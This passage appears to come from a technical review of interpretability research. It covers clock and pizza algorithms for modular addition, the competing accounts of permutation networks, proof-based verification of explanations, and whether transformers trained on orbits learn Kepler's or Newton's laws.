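These tests compare the network's outputs with the true state, W in the notation used for the Othello square D5. The outputs give indirect evidence about N, the value the network uses. A confirmed violation proves that the outputs don't follow the rules. A high score on many different states makes it likely that N matches W on similar inputs, since it is hard to allow the right continuations for dozens of moves without tracking what determines them.

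The readout R does not appear in any of the formulas, so replacing an excellent probe with a useless one would leave every score unchanged. Two networks with identical outputs would also have the same compression and distinction scores, even if they stored the state differently and a given probe was faithful to only one of them.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 1,681 illegal moves by the random-walk taxi network. In 53 per cent of cases, the strongest signal was for the wrong intersection. Restoring the true signal removed more than half of the probability of an illegal move, so the readout probably reflected a real error, as in case 2. In another 24 per cent, the strongest signal was for the true intersection, but weaker signals for other places still pushed the network towards an illegal move. A readout that gives only the strongest intersection would be true in these cases but miss the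 cause of the error. A behavioural test records an illegal move in both groups of cases.

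## Modular arithmetic: one right answer, several possible algorithms

Addition modulo p works like a clock face with p hours. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, then start again at 0. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2 and 5 + 1 gives 6. There are only p² pairs of numbers, so researchers can check a network's answer for every pair, and many small networks get them all right.

Unlike the board-game networks, which could have the position wrong, the network here gets the answer right, but several correct algorithms could have produced it. An explanation can be mathematically right, giving the correct sum for every pair, and still be unfaithful because the network uses a different method. Checking more answers will not expose the mistake, since both methods give the same answers.

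### The clock

In work that preceded the mine/yours probes for Othello, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. The network memorised those pairs early on but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call *grokking*. From the trained network's weights and activations, they reconstructed an algorithm that later papers call the *clock*:

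1. Place each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Multiply the values for a and b, and combine the products to get the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give each candidate answer c the score

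   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc),

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. Add up c's scores at several frequencies. The total is its *logit*, the number that the network converts into a probability.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer has a logit of 5 and that wrong answer has a logit of about 1.4.

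The evidence for these frequencies is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Ten directions in the hidden layer's activations correspond to the five cosines and five sines. Keeping only those directions halved the network's loss, while removing them made its predictions worse than random guessing.

The evidence for the multiplication in step 2 is weaker. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with formulas made of products of sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. But such formulas are flexible and might also fit neurons that combine a and b in some other way.

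### The pizza

Attention lets a transformer multiply one value by another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one with constant attention, which could only add the vectors for a and b before the next layer. With p = 59, both learned to answer every question correctly.

Adding the two vectors gives

(cos wa, sin wa) + (cos wb, sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

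This vector points at half the angle that represents the sum, or in the opposite direction when cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative. Its length is 2|cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which at frequency 1 is 2|cos(π(a−b)/p)|. Pairs with the same sum therefore lie along a line through the centre of the circle. The algorithm is called *pizza* because the network has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the vector.

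Doubling the angle solves both problems, because it turns (a+b)/2 into a+b and makes opposite directions coincide. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. Absolute values are easy for a layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for candidate c is then approximately

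|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the vectors for neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The vectors for 5 and 4 therefore add up to a length of 1.80, while those for 5 and 1 are nearly opposite and add up to only 0.45. The factor in the table is half of each length.

| Pair | Right answer | Factor | Clock: score of right answer (lead over next best) | Pizza: score of right answer (lead over next best) |
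|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 (0.38) | 0.90 (0.34) |
| 5, 1 | 6 | 0.22 | 1.00 (0.38) | 0.22 (0.08) |

Both algorithms answer both questions correctly, but the pizza algorithm's lead for the second pair is so small that a little noise could reverse it. Other frequencies make up for this. At frequency 2, the factor is 0.90 for 5 and 1, and 0.62 for 5 and 4. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent. The standard transformer needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent.

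The pizza network's embeddings also contained three more circles, which alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles helped with nearly opposite pairs early in training and later lost most of their influence on the output. Anyone who inferred the algorithm from the embeddings alone would have overestimated the circles' role, much as a probe can find a board representation that a network hardly uses.

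### Two diagnostics

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The two responses should be identical in a pizza network, where only the sum of the vectors matters, but they generally differ in a clock network, where the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the responses was 99.4 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33.4 per cent in the standard one.

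The second, *distance irrelevance*, uses only the logits of right answers. It takes the standard deviation of these logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averages it over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on a − b, as in a perfect implementation of the pizza algorithm, the result is 0. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with standard attention scored 0.85.

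The score is undefined for a perfect clock, because the correct answers all have the same logit and the calculation divides zero by zero. The 0.85 therefore measures variation in those logits that the clock formula does not predict. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the standard network, they found that the logits varied with a + b. They conjecture that the last step of the algorithm is imperfect.

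They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher level of attention. But these results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had such embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and their algorithms remained unexplained.

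### Why a good fit is not enough

After isolating one circle in the pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits. The clock formula explained about 75 per cent, which might have looked convincing without the pizza formula for comparison.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap. They generated artificial logits from each algorithm's formula and fitted the other algorithm's terms to them. In both directions, the wrong algorithm's terms explained 81% of the variance.

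The figure follows from the formulas. The two scores contain the same cosine, but the pizza multiplies it by F = |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. The best that the clock can do is to replace F with a constant, and the share of the variance it then explains is

(mean of F)² / (mean of F²) ≈ (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

The calculation gives the same result in either direction because it is the squared correlation between the two formulas. By this standard, the 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported is too high for a pure pizza algorithm, but it does not rule out a weaker dependence on the distance between a and b.

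A poor fit can also mislead. Sager and colleagues trained fully connected networks, which have no attention, on addition modulo 31. The clock formula explained only 57 per cent of the variance in their standard networks and 42 per cent in a modified version, less than it explains in artificial pizza logits. Yet the fitted formula alone classified every unseen pair correctly. Two comparisons also counted against the pizza algorithm. Adding pizza terms to the fit explained at most another 0.12 per cent of the variance, compared with 19 per cent for artificial pizza logits, and distance irrelevance was at least 0.976.

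About half the variance remained unexplained. In the standard networks, the unexplained parts correlated at only 0.235 between runs with different starting weights, so Sager and colleagues see little evidence of a second computation that the networks share. Each network could still have another method of its own.

### One family of algorithms?

Both diagnostics depend on how the output responds to the input, and different mechanisms can produce the same response. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all the networks follow one scheme. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders for several suitable divisors identify it within a certain range. In the proposed scheme, each frequency similarly leaves a few plausible answers, and only the right answer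 is plausible at every frequency.

In a follow-up, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks do not even differ in their internal geometry. They start from a finding that most neurons in the first hidden layer add one wave for each number before applying the nonlinearity:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

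where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the activations before the nonlinearity form a flat disc, the same one that results from adding the two vectors in the pizza. If the phases vary independently, they form a torus, the surface of a ring, which preserves a and b separately.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Both kinds of transformer mostly learned nearly equal phases and a disc-shaped representation. They also examined a group of neurons in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance within it. Networks that receive the vectors for a and b side by side formed a torus instead of a disc. Since the disc is a projection of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all four designs as learning variants of one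 solution, and conclude that the original clock does not arise naturally.

A short calculation shows how the phases can produce either output pattern. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with one hidden layer that add the inputs, so that φ = ψ. They found that the weight from a neuron to candidate c is also a wave, cos(wc + 2φ), with twice the neuron's phase. For their theory they replaced ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra exact:

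(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) · (1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)).

Multiply this by cos(wc + 2φ) and average over many neurons with evenly spread phases. Every term that still contains φ cancels out, leaving

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the pizza formula with its factor squared. If the phases φ and ψ instead vary independently, and the output wave has phase φ + ψ, the same calculation leaves ½ cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock formula and does not depend on distance. The neurons still only add two waves and apply a fixed nonlinearity.

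Spread-out phases can therefore produce a high distance irrelevance without the separate multiplication step of the original clock. The networks of Sager and colleagues also receive a and b side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus and high distance irrelevance in networks with this design. The results of Sager and colleagues fit the clock's output formula well, but they don't establish how the network computes it.

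The claim that clock and pizza are the same algorithm also goes further than the evidence. The formula for a neuron with two added waves contains no product of a term in a and a term in b, so it excludes the original clock from the start. Some neurons in the standard transformers did contain such products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured a large difference in gradient symmetricity between the two kinds of transformer, although neither diagnostic separates every network. The two kinds share most of their first-layer geometry but combine the inputs somewhat differently.

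Products are prominent in at least one other kind of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on addition modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the numbers. The model was given pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. The attention weights and the values that attention passes on contained separate waves for a and b, but products of the two waves dominated the input to the next nonlinearity. This is much closer to the second step of the clock algorithm.

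Networks can also implement the same algorithm with different numbers of neurons. Sager and colleagues modified training so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a learning signal of the same size. The effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, and their checks found the same algorithm in both cases. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. So an explanation can describe the algorithm faithfully but be wrong about how many neurons implement it.

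### Multiplication as addition

Modular multiplication seemed to need a different, messier method. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) studied several modular operations in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. Because their transformer had attention, they assumed that the algorithms rely on trigonometric identities. Nguyen (2026) recounts in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that they found no small set of important frequencies for multiplication.

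Nguyen traced the apparent disorder to how researchers had arranged the numbers. For any prime p, there is a number g whose powers modulo p include every number from 1 to p − 1. With p = 7 and g = 3, the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent is the number's *discrete logarithm*, and multiplying two numbers modulo p means adding their exponents modulo p − 1. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so the exponents add to 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The product is therefore 3³, or 6 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7.

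Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and analysed the embeddings twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once in order of their discrete logarithms. On a scale from 0 (all frequencies equally strong) to 1 (a single frequency), the concentration was 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 in the logarithm order, where four frequencies stood out. In the logarithm order, 496 of the 512 hidden neurons had more than 85 per cent of their energy at one frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

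The earlier description was accurate, since the network does use all frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order. But it made a simple computation hard to see, just as the labels "black" and "white" made the linear board in Othello-GPT hard to see. The new description is more informative because the rule of multiplication is simple in those terms. However, the evidence for it comes from patterns in the embeddings and neurons, not from interventions, and doesn't show whether the network adds the exponents with the clock or the pizza algorithm. Nguyen found the same kind of pattern for ten primes and in about 80 per cent of the runs with different starting weights.

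### The dispute over permutations

A harder test of these methods is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Carrying out two permutations in a row gives a third, and the order usually matters. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the full table of pairs has 14,400 entries. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a version in which the network learns from 40 per cent of the table and has to fill in the other 8,640 entries.

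Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with *representations*. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two permutations. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the logit

trace ρ(abc⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ leaves every object in place, which happens when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

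As evidence for this account, they found that the traces of just two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Using only those two terms reduced the loss by 70 per cent, and removing everything else in the logits left it unchanged. They also found matching matrices in the embeddings and the hidden layer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. Almost every neuron they examined responded to a permutation with one of a few fixed values, depending on the permutation's *coset*. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 2.

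One of their example neurons in effect tests whether the combined permutation moves the object in position 5 to position 1. The permutation that comes first moves this object to some position i. The second permutation moves whatever is in some position j to position 1. The object ends up in position 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron adds two numbers, one for each permutation:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
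|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first permutation, by i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the second permutation, by j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when i = j. ReLU also sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. An active neuron shows that the object does not end up in position 1. Testing all 25 combinations of a starting and a final position is enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

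Both groups studied networks that gave the right answers, and both supported their accounts with interventions. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the two accounts. One of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues identified has matrices that act on a four-dimensional space. This space contains five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix merely rearranges them, just as the permutation rearranges five objects. Let b be one of these vectors and a a fixed vector. Part of the input to a neuron is

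b · ρ(x)a = (ρ(x)⁻¹b) · a.

Since ρ(x)⁻¹b is always one of the five vectors, this number can take only five values, each corresponding to a coset. The neurons therefore both use the entries of a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

The network uses these numbers in a way that is closer to the coset account. Each neuron compares a value from the first permutation with one from the second and is inactive when they match. When it is active, it lowers the logits of the candidates that the mismatch excludes. The sum of these effects over all pairs of the five vectors depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x and y are the inputs and z is the candidate answer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for suitable representations, the right answer has the highest score.

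### Explanations that shorten a proof

Wu and colleagues' unification could be plausible but wrong, so they tested it with a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024 for networks that find the largest of four numbers. The method is based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than checking every input.

The test uses a program, the *verifier*, which receives the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false. For permutations, the verifier works roughly as follows:

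1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is too large for that difference to overturn. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

The explanation reduces the verifier's work. If the idealised logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the lead is the same for every pair of permutations, so the verifier can calculate it once instead of 14,400 times. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised and real networks will usually differ too much, and the verifier will guarantee little or nothing. The explanation's elegance and agreement with human intuition do not affect the result.

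At one extreme, a trivial verifier always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on accuracy and fast to compute, but useless. At the other, a trivial verifier runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy without any explanation. An explanation passes the test only if it gives a useful bound with less computation than the second verifier.

For permutations of five objects, the verifier Wu and colleagues built ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They obtained no useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. The accuracy guarantee is better evidence than another high percentage of explained variance, because the proof must cover everything in the weights that could change the answer.

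The method has also clarified how the network does modular addition. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues showed in 2024 that the ReLU neurons carry out a kind of numerical integration, and used this to bound the network's error in linear time. The average over phases in the calculation above is such an integral, and each neuron contributes the value at one phase. Nanda and colleagues' clock account did not explain why the network needs so many neurons per frequency or how large the remaining error can be.

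A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. For the other 55 per cent of the networks, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or it may be right but the method of bounding the difference may be too crude. A successful proof does not show that an explanation is the only possible one, since two descriptions of the same weights could both shorten the verifier's work. This version of the test works only where people can state the correct rule in advance, because the verifier has to compare the network's output with the right answer.

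## Simulated orbits: accurate predictions and disputed laws

Planetary motion, like modular addition, has more than one correct description. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size. Isaac Newton later explained these patterns with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square Law* (2026) proves geometrically that the two accounts match. A network that predicts a planet's next position could therefore be continuing an ellipse or computing a force, and both descriptions would fit the data. Since 2025, three research groups have disagreed about what such networks learn.

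### Two ways to predict the next position

Kepler's account treats the orbit as a whole. Let a be half the ellipse's longest diameter, e its eccentricity (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse) and θ the planet's angle from its closest point to the sun. The distance from the sun is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ).

Kepler's equation gives the planet's place on the ellipse at time t:

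2πt/T = E − e sin E,

where T is the period and the angle E fixes the position. A network could estimate the ellipse from a long record of positions and then continue it.

Newton's account is local. The planet's acceleration g depends only on its position x relative to the sun, whose mass is M:

g = −GM x / ‖x‖³.

If the positions are a short time Δt apart, the next one is

xᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ + Δt² gᵢ.

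The two latest positions are enough, provided the network also has a value for GM.

The accounts agree completely only if nothing but the sun attracts the planet. Real satellites depart from perfect ellipses because of disturbances, and *Relativistic Time Modeling for Lunar Positioning Navigation and Timing* (2025) describes their paths as an ellipse whose parameters change over time. The orbital simulations in this dispute omit these disturbances.

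### A different formula for each sample

In the paper that introduced the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They omitted the forces between planets because these are tiny compared with the sun's pull. They describe the data as simulations of Newton's laws, but according to the appendix, they calculated the paths by solving Kepler's equation.

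They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating the last position would give an R² of about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

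Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on small sets of labels that were linear functions of the true state, meaning the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. To see what it had learned instead, they fine-tuned it to predict forces and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers:

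1. Fine-tune the network to output the strength of the force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², for 9,000 systems of a sun and one planet. Include two labelled observations from each of 1,000 test systems.
2. Record its predictions at other moments in the test systems, choosing moments that resemble the training data.
3. Draw 1,000 of these predictions at random and list the true values of m₁, m₂ and r beside each.
4. Search for a formula that predicts the network's answers from these values. The program builds candidates from addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, and looks for a good balance of accuracy and simplicity.
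5. Repeat the search with four more random draws.

Each draw, which Vafa and colleagues call a galaxy, gave a different formula, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. As a control, they ran the same procedure on an "oracle" that receives the true state, including the masses, and predicts the force from the two most similar training examples. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five draws, so the search can find the law when the predictions follow it.

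### Reading a law from the formulas

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network on random draws from the same test systems, and the network's function did not change between draws. Most likely, no short formula fits its predictions well, so the formula found depends on which points are in the draw. The paper lists the formulas without a measure of how well they fit.

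These laws can also look like exotic theories of gravity when the network has simply failed to learn the task. No simulated planet has more than a thousandth of our sun's mass, so if m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is practically constant. The formula would then describe a network that gives nearly the same answer everywhere.

The task was also harder for the network than for the oracle. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its acceleration does not depend on its mass, so the mass cannot be inferred from the planet's path. The oracle received the masses, while the network could infer a test planet's mass only from the two force labels for that system. Forces can also differ by a factor of more than a billion across the ranges of masses and distances. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, which comes almost entirely from the largest forces. An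 oracle that copies the labels of similar examples avoids this problem.

These objections do not apply to another of their tests, in which the network had to predict the direction and relative strength of the force on the eight planets of our solar system. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the answers and scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. This scaling removes the masses from the problem. The force always points towards the sun, and its scaled strength is (r_min/r)², where r is the planet's distance from the sun and r_min is the smallest value of r. The network's predictions were still poor.

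They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion around their common centre does reveal both masses. Symbolic regression then gave a force of m₁/exp(r), which is wrong but at least grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance.

Failing such a test does not always mean that a model lacks the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law when asked.

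### A network with a place for the force

Researchers had already recovered the law of gravity from a network that had part of Newton's mechanics built in. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies, including the sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes their relative position and a learned number for each body, and outputs a vector. The larger system adds up the vectors for each body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration. This step follows Newton's second law, so the vectors represent forces and the learned numbers represent masses. The two bodies in a pair receive opposite vectors, as Newton's third law requires.

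Symbolic regression on the small network's outputs found Newton's law of gravitation. This readout has a clear target because the architecture determines which vector the rest of the system uses as the force. In a general-purpose transformer, researchers first have to establish whether such a quantity exists.

The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, so it was closer to the truth than the network and not a perfectly faithful description of it. When the true law is simple, the search's preference for simple formulas pulls the readout towards the truth, much as training a probe on true labels does.

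Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and estimated the masses again, which reduced the average error in the masses from about 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The estimates were least accurate for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus. The planets' masses were hidden in Vafa and colleagues' simulation for the same reason. Lemos and colleagues also used logarithms and measured relative errors to handle the wide range of forces.

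### A poor map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the transformer's failure to its tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network initially has no information about which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, the points of a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that these errors prevent the network from calculating gravity, which requires accurate distances.

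They studied the problem further with sine waves cut into tokens. If D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the predictions coarser.

The network may have accurate positions even if the linear map in its token vectors is poor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store them nonlinearly, and later layers could also build a better map. The network's predictions are so precise that it must combine the tokens accurately somewhere.

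They instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly when it continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network more robust to such errors. With the right amount of noise, it beat the token version at every training set size they tried. Without noise it could do worse, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better.

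### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

Liu and colleagues then varied how many earlier positions the network could use and trained linear probes on its activations. For Newton's account, they probed for the strength of the force and its two components. For Kepler's, they probed for the length and width of the ellipse and for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and has a length that depends on the orbit's eccentricity. The table gives the probes' approximate R² values.

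| Positions in the context | Ellipse parameters | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. If they are right, the 0.9 scores show that a network may not use a quantity even when a probe recovers it accurately. A researcher who probed the two-position network only for ellipses would get an R² of 0.9 and might conclude that the network fits ellipses. The same researcher could make the opposite mistake with the other network.

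Scores of this size are unsurprising. In this data set GM is always 1, so a planet's position determines its acceleration, and its position and velocity together determine the whole ellipse. A network that represents the current motion well will also contain much of the information needed for both accounts.

The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 still matters, because 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much variance unexplained. If accurate predictions require a more precise estimate of the force than a linear probe can find, the later layers cannot rely on that linear readout alone.

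The task itself gives a better argument that the two-position network uses the acceleration gᵢ. Motion at constant velocity would give a next position of 2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, and for short intervals the network only has to add Δt²gᵢ. Some form of the acceleration must therefore affect its output. The probe does not show whether the network computes it with an inverse-square rule or with an approximation that works only at the distances in the training data.

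The short context also has drawbacks. Networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Two positions are enough only because GM never changes. In Vafa and colleagues' simulation, the suns have different masses, so a network would need at least one more position to determine how strongly the sun pulls.

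### Frozen probes against fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test is flawed because fine-tuning changes the network's weights and may destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept its weights fixed and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They tested this probe and several alternatives on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

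| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The first row shows that the probe does not simply read the force from the positions. But the paper does not report results for a probe on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from training.

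Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights changed most in the later layers, whose activations became very different from the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance each fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They describe this as erasure, which seems too strong a term for a drop of that size.

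They attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, which come only from our own solar system, so the star always has the same mass. The linear probe learned from a sample of the much more varied pretraining data. The comparison therefore seems to change both the method and the data, and a probe trained on our solar system alone might also have failed elsewhere. Narrow data also can't explain Vafa and colleagues' five formulas, which came from a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different suns.

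The frozen probe mostly did well for the planets of our solar system, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus and its average error was around 70 per cent for Uranus. The fine-tuned network did much worse, with a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter.

Internò and colleagues also claim to have recovered the inverse-square law by symbolic regression on the probe's output. They list three formulas. The simplest gives the force as 1/(1/r + 1.16), which grows with distance. The second, made of three nested sines, also grows with distance over at least the inner part of the simulated range. Only the third contains an inverse-square term, 0.1/r², and it adds a sine term that they call residual noise. These results are evidence that the activations contain some information about the force, but not that the network has learned Newton's law.

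The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for forces in the network they call Keplerian. Liu and colleagues take a rough readout of the force as a sign that the network relies on something else, while the other group takes it as evidence that physics has emerged.

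Vafa and colleagues' claim also holds in a limited form, because the activations can contain information about the force that has little influence on how the network learns a new task. A fixed probe may find this information because its training on force labels selects the right directions, while fine-tuning on other examples may not select them.

### When fine-tuning rescues a failed model

Internò and colleagues ran the same comparison on three simulated fluids, using networks trained to predict the fluid's next state. The probe had to read the total internal energy, the energy stored in the gas apart from its motion as a whole.

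In a turbulent layer of gas, the probe on the best network's activations reached a correlation of 0.83, and symbolic regression gave E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure and the true rule is E = 1.5P. Since pressure was one of the network's inputs, this result shows little about what the network had learned. A probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.32, but it had a separate weight for every point in space. The activation probe used the same weights everywhere and summed the results, which suits this rule much better.

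In a simulation of a red supergiant star, the correlation was 0.91 and the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density of the gas and v is its speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for kinetic energy and point out that it has the right units. But internal energy does not include the kinetic energy of the flow, so the term is more likely to be an error or a stand-in for something correlated with ρv².

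Fine-tuning increased the average error only slightly, from 36.9 to 41.2 per cent in the turbulent layer and from 18.2 to 21.1 per cent in the supergiant. Changing the weights therefore does not always cause a collapse like the one in the orbital experiment.

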